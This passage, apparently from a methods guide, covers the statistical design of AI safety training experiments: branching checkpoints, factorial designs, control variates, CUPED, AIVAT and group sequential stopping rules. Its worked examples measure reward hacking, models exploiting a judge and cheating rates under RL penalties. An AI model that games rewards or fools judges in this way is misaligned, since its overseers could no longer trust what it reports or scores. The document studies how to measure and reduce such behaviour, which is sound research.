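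*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) gave every branch the same amount of training. Six branches started from one checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter model, taken after 49 billion tokens, and each trained on a different kind of text for 500 million tokens. All six then received identical fine-tuning. After this, the branches trained on web text and on text about safety refused harmful requests about equally often. GRPO training on greatest common divisors then cut refusal by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch, although both learned the arithmetic equally well.

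The three seeds in that comparison varied only the stages after the branch-specific text. Their results show that the two branches differed, but not that safety text would have the same effect on another pretraining run. Repeating the experiment on a second model family, with preference optimisation instead of GRPO, gave a difference in the same direction. This is better evidence on whether the effect generalises than more seeds from the first checkpoint would have been.

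The same study shows why three seeds can't establish how strongly branches are correlated. Under GRPO, the two refusal losses had standard deviations of 2.8 and 3.3 points, but their difference had a standard deviation of only 1.0, which implies a seed correlation of about 0.96. Under preference optimisation, the corresponding figures were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9, which imply a correlation of about −1.

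### What a branch leaves out

A branch at step $t$ tests an intervention that begins at step $t$. In Wu and Tang's experiments, successful hacking became dominant after about step 25, so a penalty introduced at step 100 would have tested whether training can remove hacking, not whether it can prevent it. To study prevention, the team has to branch before the behaviour is established, so the branches share less of their training. It could also branch each parent run just after its first successful hack, but the result would then apply only to runs that reach that point.

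Starting time also affected the results of pretraining experiments. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) began removing and rephrasing harmful text after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, the later starts often gave the most robust models, but starting at the beginning made models easier to steer towards safe answers. Lu and colleagues repeated their preference-optimisation experiment at later checkpoints. The safety text's advantage fell from 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens to 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 3.0-point figure is very uncertain because its three pairs had a standard deviation of 4.5 points, but shorter windows at the first checkpoint also had less effect.

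An effect can also fade after the branch. Most of the safety text's protection disappeared when Lu and colleagues followed it with 500 million tokens of filtered web text. The branching protocol in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) therefore measures the effect twice, shortly after the branch and at the end of training.

The most tempting mistake is to count branches as independent runs. *Shared Global KV with Layer-Specific Local History* (2026) avoids this by recording which longer runs continue earlier ones and stating that these continuations add no independent seed. Lyu and colleagues predicted which pattern a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the starting model produced each pattern by how often the judge accepted it. They compared this with a simpler prediction that used only how often the model produced each pattern. In the 18 runs with exploitation,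 the product was right every time and the simpler prediction was wrong 12 times (p = 0.0005). But the 18 runs came from only nine starting checkpoints, and runs from the same checkpoint share the same production frequencies. Lyu and colleagues also report the results by checkpoint. The simpler prediction failed at five of the nine, and the same test then gives p = 0.06. The product still looks like the better predictor, but this is much less certain than it would be with 18 independent runs.

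### Testing two interventions on the same runs

A team with two interventions, such as a penalty and a special prompt, can test both at once in a factorial design, which trains models with neither, with each alone and with both. With five runs of each combination, the team estimates the penalty's effect by comparing the ten runs that had the penalty with the ten that did not, and it estimates the prompt's effect from the same 20 runs in the same way. Two separate experiments of equal precision would need 40 runs, or 30 if they shared a control arm. If the team trains all four combinations from each checkpoint, each checkpoint also serves as a block.

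How many runs a factorial design saves depends on what the team wants to know. Suppose the cheating rate is 60 per cent with neither intervention, 10 per cent with the penalty alone, 20 per cent with the prompt alone and 8 per cent with both. The penalty lowers cheating by 50 points on its own but by only 12 when the prompt is already there. The factorial average is 31 points, which isn't the penalty's effect in either situation. Safety interventions are likely to overlap like this because cheating can't fall below zero. The difference between the penalty's two effects is called an interaction. Its standard error is twice that of the average effect, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size.

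*Probe with Participation Trophies* compared a checkpoint from the end of general pretraining with one from shortly afterwards, when training on more specialised data had begun. The researchers trained each checkpoint with random rewards, either on its own answers or on the other's, and ran each of the four combinations 16 times. On the earlier checkpoint's answers, the mean gain in accuracy was 0.6 points for the earlier checkpoint and 4.5 for the later one. On the later checkpoint's answers, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. The later checkpoint gained more from both sources, but testing only one source would not have shown that its advantage was larger on its own answers (10.8 points) than on the earlier checkpoint's (3.9 points).

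### Hyperparameters in both arms

Hyperparameters are the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Patterson and colleagues regard an algorithm as fully specified only once its hyperparameters are fixed, so a test at one learning rate compares two particular versions of the algorithms. A penalty changes the size of the rewards and may change which learning rate works best. If the team tunes only the arm with the penalty, any improvement may come from the tuning rather than the penalty.

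Patterson and colleagues recommend tuning first and then comparing the chosen versions in a second experiment. Both arms should get the same number of settings and tuning runs, on seeds that the comparison does not reuse. Reveron-Fonseca met only part of this standard, trying three learning rates on three separate seeds for each of two new memory-free agents but keeping the original rate for the agent with memory. The search selected the original rate for the wide memory-free network. A search might also have improved the agent with memory, so the small remaining gap between it and the wide network could be an underestimate.

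The alternative is to treat the learning rate as a block and run both arms at each of several rates. This estimates an average effect over plausible settings and shows whether the intervention works at only one of them. Lu and colleagues ran preference optimisation in both branches at two learning rates. The lower rate reduced the loss of refusal in both branches, but the gap between the branches remained.

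### Schruben and Margolin's rule

For simulation experiments, Schruben and Margolin (1978) proposed a rule for assigning random numbers in designs that can be split into two blocks with each factor balanced within each block. Every run in one block uses the same random numbers, and every run in the other uses their antithetic counterparts, which replace each number $u$ between 0 and 1 with $1-u$. A lucky draw in one block should therefore become an unlucky one in the other.

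In a factorial experiment with a penalty and a prompt, one block would contain the run with neither and the run with both, and the other would contain the two runs with exactly one. Each block has one run with the penalty and one without, so the noise they share cancels from the penalty's average effect. The same holds for the prompt. Antithetic numbers give the two blocks opposite noise, which cancels from the overall mean but makes the interaction noisier, because the interaction equals the difference between the blocks.

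*Robust simulation design for generalised linear models in conditions of heteroscedasticity* (Gill, Warne and colleagues, 2022) writes the rule as a model in which each stream of random numbers adds a random block effect. Two runs with the same stream have correlation $\rho_+$, and two with antithetic streams have correlation $-\rho_-$. In a calculation for ten runs and six unknown coefficients, the paper compares separate streams, one common stream and an optimised mixture of common and antithetic streams. The results imply that the typical variance of a coefficient is about 36 per cent lower with the common stream and 48 per cent lower with the mixture than with separate streams. The calculation assumes that both correlations exist and that each is equally likely to have any size from 0 to 1.

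That assumption is doubtful for training runs. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, the correlation between arms with the same seed was about zero, and nothing suggests that antithetic numbers would produce opposite models. When a language model samples a word, $1-u$ selects from the other end of a vocabulary whose order is arbitrary. A shuffled dataset has no natural opposite. The rule is more likely to work in a simulated environment such as Sharma's economy, where antithetic shocks could turn a boom into a slump, but that contrast would still have to persist through training.

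Even in ordinary simulation, researchers check the Schruben-Margolin strategy's assumptions before relying on it. *Validation of Simulation Analysis Methods for the Schruben-Margolin Correlation-Induction Strategy* tests whether the results are jointly normal, whether they have the assumed correlations and whether the regression model fits. Results would fail the normality test if hacking were all-or-nothing. *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation* warns that combining the two techniques can create unwanted negative correlations between the systems, and recommends pilot runs to choose between them. A safety experiment would gain little from the strategy anyway, because the antithetic block mainly makes the estimate of the overall mean more precise, while the team wants to estimate the difference between arms.

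### A fixed list of environments or a sample

When the blocks are environments, the team has to decide whether to treat them as a fixed list or as a sample from a wider class. With a fixed list, the claim is about the average effect in those environments, and the error comes only from noise between runs. With a sample, the claim extends to untested environments in that class, so the error also includes variation in the effect between environments.

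Treating the environments as a sample rather than a fixed list can change the conclusion. Suppose a penalty lowers cheating by 30, 25, 2 and −1 points in four coding environments, with enough runs in each to make these figures nearly exact. The average fall in those four is 14 points, with hardly any uncertainty. As an estimate for coding environments in general, the same average has a standard error of 7.9 points and a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 11. Sellam and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared models trained from scratch on the altered text with models that had only continued training on it. The difference in bias had p = 0.005 when the 60 occupations used as test items were treated as a fixed list, and p = 0.132 when both the occupations and the seeds were treated as samples.

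Researchers usually pick safety environments because models can cheat in them, so the environments are rarely a random sample. Lyu and colleagues likewise chose their four core judges to range from easily fooled to almost never fooled. They then tested their prediction on three judges they had not used to develop it, and the prediction was correct about the first exploited pattern in all five runs where exploitation occurred. Held-out blocks like these give direct evidence of transfer without assuming random sampling.

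A mixed model is a regression that treats the arms as fixed and the blocks as a sample, and estimates the variance between blocks from the data. Most teams have too few blocks to use one. If the effect's standard deviation across environments is $s$, the 95 per cent interval for the average effect extends at least $2.5s$ either way with three environments, $1.2s$ with five and $0.7s$ with ten, however many runs the team trains in each. The estimate of $s$ is also rough, like any standard deviation from a small pilot. Even with 25 data recipes, Chang and colleagues got a very wide interval for the recipe's share of the variance. With fewer than about five environments, a team should treat them as a fixed list, report the effect in each one and limit its claim to those.

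## Control variates and adjustment for covariates

Blocking cancels differences between runs that a team can balance before training. A team can also measure something about each run, called a control variate, and subtract the part of the outcome that it predicts. Suppose the ten runs in one arm start from randomly chosen checkpoints that cheat on 6 per cent of problems on average before RL, while the average over all available checkpoints is 5 per cent. If each extra percentage point before RL predicts about 4 extra points afterwards, the choice of checkpoints has added about 4 points to the arm's final cheating rate. The team would then correct a measured rate of 30 per cent to about 26 per cent.

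The correction needs no extra training, and it has greatly reduced the data needed in poker and online trials. A good control variate is hard to find for training runs, because few measurements taken before an intervention starts predict which seeds will go wrong.

### The estimator and its best coefficient

Let $Y$ be a run's outcome and $C$ its control, whose mean $\mu$ the team knows. The control variate estimate from $n$ runs is

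$$\hat Y = \bar Y - \beta(\bar C - \mu).$$

Since $\bar C$ equals $\mu$ on average, the correction averages zero, and the estimate is unbiased for any coefficient $\beta$ chosen in advance. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2 - 2\beta\operatorname{Cov}(Y,C) + \beta^2\sigma_C^2}{n}.$$

As a function of $\beta$ this is a parabola, with its lowest point at $\beta^* = \operatorname{Cov}(Y,C)/\sigma_C^2$, the slope of the regression line of outcome on control. Substituting $\beta^*$ gives

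$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y) = (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n},$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between a run's outcome and its control, rather than the seed correlation between arms. A negative correlation helps as much as a positive one. But because of the square, weak controls are nearly worthless. A correlation of 0.3 removes 9 per cent of the variance, whereas a seed correlation of 0.3 removes 30 per cent from a paired comparison.

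### The price of estimating the coefficient

In practice, the team has to estimate $\beta$ from the same few runs, and the error in that slope adds variance of its own. Lavenberg and Welch (1981) discussed this loss in a survey of control variables in simulation, and Lavenberg, Moeller and Welch (1982) quantified it. With $q$ controls and $n$ runs, the variance is multiplied by

$$\frac{n-2}{n-q-2}.$$

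One control therefore lowers the variance only if $\rho^2$ exceeds $1/(n-2)$, which is 1/3 for five runs and 1/8 for ten. With three runs the factor is infinite. The table gives the variance after adjusting for one control, as a percentage of the unadjusted variance.

| Correlation with the control | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | Best coefficient known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 137 | 104 | 96 | 91 |
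| 0.5 | 113 | 86 | 79 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 77 | 58 | 54 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 22 | 20 | 19 |

The loss grows quickly with the number of controls. Using three controls with ten runs multiplies the variance by 1.6, so together they must explain 37.5 per cent of the outcome variance to break even. *Efficiency of Multivariate Control Variates in Monte Carlo Simulation* likewise reports good results when the number of controls is fairly small. The loss formula also assumes that outcomes and controls are jointly normal. According to *Control variate remedies* (1990), most of the theory makes such an assumption, usually joint normality. Hacking rates that finish near 0 or 100 per cent violate it, so the table is only a rough guide for these endpoints.

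### Controls that the intervention changes

To estimate one arm's average, the team must know the control's mean or have a cheap way to estimate it. In a comparison between two arms, the mean drops out:

$$\hat\Delta = (\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0) - \beta(\bar C_1 - \bar C_0).$$

The adjustment works only if the control variate has the same mean in both arms. Random assignment guarantees this for anything measured before the intervention starts. If the intervention shifts the control variate's mean by $\delta$, the estimated effect is wrong by $-\beta\delta$ on average, and more runs don't reduce that error.

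Reward late in training is a tempting control, because training software logs it anyway and it often tracks hacking closely. Suppose a penalty truly lowers cheating from 60 to 20 per cent. Cheating earns reward, so the penalty also lowers late reward from 0.90 to 0.70. Within each arm, a run with 0.1 more reward cheats 15 points more, which makes $\beta$ 150 points per unit of reward. The adjusted effect is

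$$-40 - 150 \times (-0.20) = -10 \text{ points}.$$

The adjustment has removed three quarters of a real benefit, and it can also produce an apparent effect where none exists. If false alarms from the monitor lower late reward by 0.1 without changing how often the model cheats, the adjusted estimate shows a 15-point rise in cheating. In both cases the standard error shrinks, which makes the wrong estimate look more reliable.

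Adjusting for a measurement taken after an intervention has acted can remove more of the intervention's effect when that measurement predicts the outcome well. Wong and colleagues extended their coding runs on the easier problems from 400 steps to 800, and each seed's hacking rate barely changed. The rate at step 400 would therefore be an almost perfect control for the rate at step 800, but adjusting for it would remove nearly the whole effect of any intervention that acted before step 400. A team that can show such stability can instead stop at step 400 and use the other half of its compute to run more seeds.

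### Analysis of covariance and online trials

Statisticians usually make this adjustment with analysis of covariance, a regression of the outcome on the arm and the covariate together:

$$Y_i = \alpha + \Delta T_i + \beta C_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

$T_i$ is 1 for runs with the intervention and 0 for the others, and the fitted $\Delta$ is the adjusted effect. Both arms provide data for estimating $\beta$, so estimating it adds less variance than it would with a single arm. With one covariate and $n$ runs per arm, it multiplies the variance by $(2n-3)/(2n-4)$. Adjustment then reduces the variance overall if $\rho^2$ exceeds 1/7 with five runs per arm or 1/17 with ten, which correspond to correlations of 0.38 and 0.24. Estimating the coefficient from the data can also bias the estimated effect slightly, as *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) points out for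 randomised experiments.

Internet companies use the same idea under the name CUPED (Controlled Experiments Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data). The covariate is typically a user's own behaviour before the trial began. Deng, Xu and colleagues, in *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data*, cut the variance by about half at the search engine Bing. This implies a correlation of about 0.7 between the covariate and the outcome, and lets a trial reach the same power with half the users. Deng, Xifara and colleagues (2023) report that major experimentation platforms have since adopted and extended the method. LaunchDarkly, one such platform, describes CUPED in its documentation as a special case of analysis of covariance and restricts covariates to variables that the treatment doesn't affect. Lin and Crespo (2024), in *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment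 and in-experiment data*, also use data from the trial itself, where meeting that restriction takes much more care.

CUPED works because users' behavior before an experiment helps predict their behavior during it. Someone who searched a lot last month will probably search a lot this month, whichever version of the site they see. A training run that starts from the same weights as every other run has no history of its own, so a team has to find another covariate that differs between runs.

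### What predicts the outcome of a training run

The behaviour of the starting checkpoint can serve as a control only if the runs start from different checkpoints, because otherwise it is the same for every run and cannot explain differences between them. Even across checkpoints, it does not reliably predict results under RL. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter coding model for five durations, then gave each version the same GRPO training with three seeds. Longer fine-tuning raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt before RL from 15 to 19 per cent, but lowered the highest chance of solving a problem within ten attempts during RL from 81 to 48 per cent. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.75.

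Their explanation is that long fine-tuning makes the model's answers too similar. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers, so it learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. The entropy of the starting model, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, correlated with the result at +0.69. On a second model, however, four checkpoints ranked in the same order before and after RL, which would happen by chance one time in 24. A coefficient from the first model could therefore have the wrong sign for the second.

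Other studies are just as mixed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that a model's chance of solving a problem within several attempts may indicate whether RL will help it. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), more fine-tuning examples raised a Mistral model's scores both before and after RL, but raised Qwen3 models' scores only before RL. Deng and colleagues found in *SimHack* that hacking could take longer to become dominant in a model that hacked more before training. These studies all compare checkpoints that researchers deliberately made different, so they overstate how much a team could predict among ordinary checkpoints.

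**Scores at a branch point.** A run that has already trained for a while has earlier scores that can serve as a control, and how well they predict the final result depends on when they are measured. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train small models to write nonsense syllables or numbers, which a language model judge with a favourite animal then scored. They trained models in pairs whose judges favoured different animals and measured how far the two models' own preferences moved apart over 80 steps. The table shows how well the gap at an earlier step predicted the final gap across seeds, and how much variance a control with that correlation would leave in a comparison of ten runs per arm.

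| Step, out of 80 | Correlation with the final gap | Variance remaining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 0 | 106 |
| 32 | 0.47 | 83 |
| 48 | 0.74 | 48 |
| 64 | 0.90 | 20 |

These gaps are not valid controls, because the two judges had already begun to make the models differ, but they suggest how late in training a team would have to measure a control. A control measured after a tenth of training would be useless. One that halves the variance would only be available after three fifths of training, which is often too late to test prevention. Bjorck and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a simulated walking task. Of 40 runs, several had learned nothing by the halfway point, and most of those never recovered.

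When every parent run branches into both arms, the score at the branch point cancels out of the comparison. Adjusting for that score helps only when each parent continues in just one arm, as when a team randomly assigns an intervention to half of 20 runs already under way. If the team has saved the full training state, branching each run into both arms is usually better.

The average difficulty of a run's sampled prompts can serve as a control variate when each run draws its own training prompts, since some runs get harder ones. The team knows the control's exact mean, which is the average difficulty of the whole pool. But this control hardly varies between runs. A run of 200 steps with 16 prompts per step draws 3,200 prompts. If pass rates on single prompts have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 3,200 independent draws has a standard deviation of only about half a point.

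Pass rates also predict the effect of training only weakly. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) evaluated 18 trained versions of two small mathematics models on problems that the original models rarely solved. The original model's pass rate on a problem correlated with the average gain on that problem at only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other. The gains of one existing checkpoint predicted those of a separately trained run better, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34. These correlations are across problems, so they don't show whether a run that draws harder prompts ends up differently. They are more relevant to testing, where a team could use an old checkpoint's results on a large bank of problems to correct for an unusually hard test sample, although testing both arms on the same problems already cancels most of that difficulty.

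The draw of data could still affect results in ways other than through average difficulty, as it may have for Sahu and Pandey's web agent, but giving both arms the same draw is a simpler remedy than adjustment. A team that adjusts for difficulty instead needs to use the difficulty of the prompts originally drawn, because a filter that discards flagged answers and replaces their prompts changes the difficulty of the resulting set.

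**Cheap runs with the same settings.** A team could pair each large run with a small one and use the small run's result as the control. It would then have to estimate the control's mean from additional small runs. *Sim2Val* (2025), which combines real-world tests with cheaper surrogate tests, derives the best coefficient for this case. With $n$ pairs and $k$ additional cheap results, it is $k/(n+k)$ times the usual one, and the remaining share of the variance becomes

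$$1 - \frac{k}{n+k}\,\rho^2.$$

Ten pairs and 50 extra small runs would preserve five sixths of the variance reduction. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance would fall by 21 per cent instead of 25, before accounting for the loss from estimating the coefficient.

Small runs can predict differences between training recipes well. Deng and colleagues fitted their simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict when hacking would become dominant in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes not used in the fitting. The predicted and actual median onsets had a rank correlation of 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe on the larger model to predict the ranking in five other runs gave a lower correlation of 0.67.

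But a control variate needs a correlation across seeds within one recipe, which the 0.85 doesn't measure. The closest evidence comes from Reveron-Fonseca's two kinds of agent, which couldn't share initial weights and had a seed correlation of about zero. A small model and a large one can't share initial weights either, so small runs are probably a poor way to correct for the effect of the seed on a large run, though they are a good way to choose which recipes to test.

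*Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Khairy and Balaprakash, 2022) uses an approximate simulation to reduce noise within RL training. The agent acts in an environment that takes a lot of compute to run, and the same actions are replayed in an approximation that takes much less. Because the rewards in the two are correlated, the agent can estimate each action's value with less noise and learn better from a limited number of episodes in the full environment. This improves learning within a single run, and in an experiment it would be part of the training method in both arms.

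### Savings in evaluation

The evidence for control variates is much stronger when the model's weights are fixed. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) estimated how often people prefer one language model's answers to another's. A cheap model judges every pair of answers, and people judge a random subset. The method then corrects the human average using the difference between the cheap judge's average on the subset and its average on all the pairs. Even a badly biased judge doesn't bias the result, because the same bias appears in both of its averages.

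The fraction of human labels saved is $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and model judgments. On the Chatbot Arena dataset, the best off-the-shelf judges saved 12.2 per cent of the labels on average, and a reward model fine-tuned on human judgments of other models saved 24.8 per cent. These savings imply correlations of only about 0.35 and 0.5. In repeated subsamples, the actual reduction in error closely matched the formula.

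A safety team could use the same design to measure cheating, with a cheap monitor checking every test answer and people checking a few hundred. The intervention may well change the monitor's scores, but that isn't a problem here as long as the team calculates the monitor's average separately for each trained model.

Poker researchers have achieved larger savings because they know the exact probability of each deal. Their method, AIVAT, uses a heuristic value function to estimate how good each situation is for a player. For every card dealt, it takes the value of the resulting situation and subtracts the average value over all the cards that could have been dealt. This difference measures luck. Its mean is zero even if the heuristic is poor, so subtracting it from the winnings introduces no bias. Where a player's strategy is known, AIVAT also corrects for the luck in that player's random choices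 and averages over the other hands the player could have held. *AIVAT* (2016) reports a threefold reduction in standard deviation, enough to reach the same significance with a tenth of the data.

Over 10,000 hands against professionals, the poker program Pluribus lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, with a standard error of 88. The AIVAT correction changed the estimate to a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25. Matching that precision with raw winnings would take about 12 times as many hands.

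The freedom to choose any value function is also a weakness. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, tuned the function on the same Pluribus hands they used for evaluation. When they minimised the variance, all 14 players appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, although poker is zero-sum. When they tuned it for significance instead, they could obtain statistically significant wins for every player or, with a different function, significant losses for every player. They conclude that researchers must fix the value function before seeing the evaluation data. The same applies to the choice of covariates in a training experiment.

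Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands on which the value function is uncertain, and report that this cuts the number of hands needed by 43.0 per cent. That reduction is relative to using the same value function with equal weights, which was noisier than using no correction. Compared with the raw winnings, their method lowered the standard error from 88 to 75, which cuts the number of hands needed by about 27 per cent. The weighting can also introduce some bias.

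These evaluation methods all reduce evaluation noise but not seed variance. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid worlds, evaluation noise made up a quarter of the variance in the difference between two agents on the same seed, so even cutting that noise tenfold would reduce the number of runs needed by only about 22 per cent.

In principle, a team could correct for luck in training as AIVAT does for luck in cards, because the team controls every random draw. It would need a function that predicts a model's final behaviour from a partly trained state, and it would have to average that prediction over batches and answers that the run never used. Kim and Choi tried a simpler prediction from the starting model's gradients and the answers each run sampled. It got the direction of the final gap between runs right in 55 of 102 pairs, about as often as chance would.

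## Sequential designs that add runs until the answer is clear

A team that can't remove much of the noise between runs can still avoid training more runs than it needs by adding them in batches, but testing after each batch raises the false positive rate. Suppose a team trains five runs per arm, tests the difference at the 0.05 level, and keeps adding five more until the result is significant or it has tested five batches. An intervention that does nothing then has a 14 per cent chance of producing a significant result. The false positive rate is 8 per cent for two tests, 19 per cent for ten and 25 per cent for twenty, according to the University of Washington lecture slides *Interim Monitoring* (2023). A team that could keep adding runs for ever would eventually get a significant result from any intervention.

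Medical statisticians have known for decades that repeated testing raises the overall error rate. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that a significance threshold of 1.07 per cent at each of ten tests keeps that rate at 5 per cent. He also wanted researchers to specify the number and timing of the tests in the protocol.

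Looking at results early does no harm if the look can't end the study. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* looked after three runs per arm, which was harmless if the researchers would have added three more per arm whatever they saw.

### Group sequential tests

In a group sequential test, the team decides beforehand the maximum number of batches of runs, the size of each batch, and the threshold that applies after each one. After every batch, it tests for an effect using all the runs so far. If the result crosses the threshold, the team stops and reports an effect. Otherwise it trains the next batch, up to the maximum.

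Let $Z_k$ be the difference between the arms after batch $k$, divided by its standard error. The thresholds $c_1, \dots, c_K$ must satisfy

$$P(|Z_1| \ge c_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } |Z_K| \ge c_K) = 0.05$$

when the intervention does nothing. Later tests reuse the earlier runs, so the results are correlated. With equal batches, $Z_j$ and $Z_k$ have correlation $\sqrt{j/k}$ for $j \le k$. A Bonferroni correction ignores this and would demand p < 0.01 at each of five looks, which is stricter than necessary.

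Pocock's rule (1977) uses the same threshold at every look. For five looks it is 2.413, or p < 0.0158. O'Brien and Fleming's rule (1979) starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ at look $k$, giving 4.562, 3.226, 2.634, 2.281 and 2.040. The last threshold is only slightly higher than in a fixed design, so the cap on runs barely has to rise. Under Pocock's rule, a team that reaches the last batch with p = 0.03 has to report no significant effect, although the same runs would have been significant in a fixed design. Pocock himself recommends against his rule, according to the University of Washington slides.

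Suppose runs have a standard deviation of 5 points and the team wants a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point fall in cheating. A fixed design would then need about 21 runs per arm. The table shows two schedules, each with three looks, based on the thresholds and stopping probabilities in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*.

| | After batch 1 | After batch 2 | After batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
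| **Pocock, 8 runs per arm in each batch** | | | |
| Stop if p is below | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Smallest difference that stops the study (points) | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Chance of detecting the 5-point fall here | 39% | 34% | 17% |
| **O'Brien–Fleming, 7 runs per arm in each batch** | | | |
| Stop if p is below | 0.0005 | 0.014 | 0.045 |
| Smallest difference that stops the study (points) | 9.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
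| Chance of detecting the 5-point fall here | 6% | 53% | 31% |

If the fall is real, the Pocock schedule uses about 15 runs per arm on average and the O'Brien–Fleming schedule about 17. If the intervention does nothing, both almost always reach their caps, which are 24 runs per arm for Pocock and 21 for O'Brien–Fleming. O'Brien–Fleming is therefore the safer choice for a team that doubts its intervention works, because it adds almost no runs compared with a fixed design.

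A single early look takes even less planning and nearly as few runs. Weigl and Ponocny (2020), in *Group Sequential Designs Applied in Psychological Research*, used a two-stage design with a compromise between the two rules, which raised the maximum sample by 3.4 per cent. When they applied it after the fact to survey data from 176 people, they found that the study would have stopped after 88.

These thresholds assume that the test statistic follows a bell curve, which is doubtful with seven runs per arm. A team can still compare a t-test's p-value with the thresholds in the table as an approximation. The exact reshuffling test can't meet the strictest threshold, which is O'Brien–Fleming's for the first look. With seven runs per arm, the test's smallest possible p-value is 0.0006, just above that threshold.

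### Uneven batches and hopeless studies

Runs crash and clusters fill up, so batches are seldom the planned size. Lan and DeMets solved this in 1983 with an error-spending function, which fixes how much of the allowed error the team may have used once it has a fraction $t$ of the planned runs. A popular choice, for the 2.5 per cent allowed in each direction, is

$$\alpha^*(t) = 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.2414}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right],$$

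where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve below $x$. At each look, the team calculates $\alpha^*(t)$ and solves for the threshold that brings the total error so far up to that amount. In the University of Washington's example, the looks come at 29, 55 and 100 per cent of the data. The function allows 0.003, 0.25 and 2.5 per cent by those points, which gives thresholds of 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97. The Pocock-like function in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, $\alpha\log(1+(e-1)t)$, would already have spent 1 per cent at the first of these looks. The timing may depend on the cluster, but not on the results. A team that brings a look forward because the difference has just become large loses the guarantee.

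A team can also stop because success has become unlikely, which statisticians call stopping for futility. Conditional power is the chance that the study will end in a significant result, given the data so far and an assumption about the remaining runs. If $\theta$ is the value of $Z$ that the assumed effect would produce on average at the end, and $c$ is the final threshold, it is approximately

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c - \sqrt{t}\,Z_t - \theta(1-t)}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right).$$

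Suppose the O'Brien–Fleming team finds no difference after 14 of its 21 runs per arm. Even if the intervention lowers cheating by 5 points, the chance that the finished experiment will detect the effect, called conditional power, is about 5 per cent. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, give 10 to 20 per cent as the usual level below which a trial counts as futile. If the team had instead seen a 1-point fall, conditional power would be 20 per cent assuming the planned effect of 5 points, but 1 per cent assuming the observed effect of 1 point. Because the answer depends on the assumed effect, the team should choose that assumption in advance.

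Stopping for futility can't create false positives, but it reduces power, because a few of the abandoned studies would have gone on to detect an effect. Stata's *GSD intro* distinguishes binding futility rules, which the team must obey, from non-binding ones, which it may overrule. Non-binding rules need slightly more runs but suit a research team better, because someone will usually want to run another batch after the rule is met.

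### Early stopping exaggerates the effect

Studies that stop early tend to overestimate the effect, because they stop when the observed difference happens to be large. Under the O'Brien–Fleming schedule, a study of a true 5-point effect can stop after the first batch only if the observed difference is at least 9.3 points.

*Sequential methods and trial protocols* measures this bias in a simulation with Pocock's rule, ten looks and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The estimated effect averaged 0.53 in studies that reached significance, 0.23 in the others and 0.45 across all studies. A fixed design with the same 75 per cent power would also exaggerate the effect in significant studies, but only to about 0.41, and its average across all studies would be correct.

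After an early stop, the ordinary confidence interval is also too narrow and the ordinary p-value is too small. Corrections exist, but researchers rarely use them. If the size of the effect matters, a simpler remedy is to train one more batch of runs, with the number of runs fixed in advance, and estimate the effect from that batch alone.

### AdaStop: reshuffling in batches

Mathieu and colleagues built AdaStop for deep RL, where scores are often far from normally distributed and researchers train several agents in parallel. It combines a group sequential design with the reshuffling test. In their main experiments, each algorithm gets up to $K = 6$ batches of $N = 5$ runs, for a maximum of 30 runs.

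After batch $k$, the test statistic for two arms is the absolute difference between their total scores:

$$T_k = \left|\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(x_{n,i} - y_{n,i})\right|,$$

where $x_{n,i}$ and $y_{n,i}$ are the scores of the $n$-th run of each arm in batch $i$. The program then reshuffles the arm labels within every batch, up to 10,000 times, and recalculates $T_k$ for each reshuffling. It ignores reshufflings that would have stopped the study at an earlier look. The threshold is the value that at most a share $\alpha/K$ of all reshufflings exceed, so the error over all $K$ looks adds up to at most $\alpha$.

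With five runs per arm, the scores can be split in 126 distinct ways, and $\alpha/K$ is 0.05/6, or 1 in 120. The study can therefore stop after the first batch only if the real labels give the largest difference of all 126 splits, meaning every run in one arm scored higher than every run in the other.

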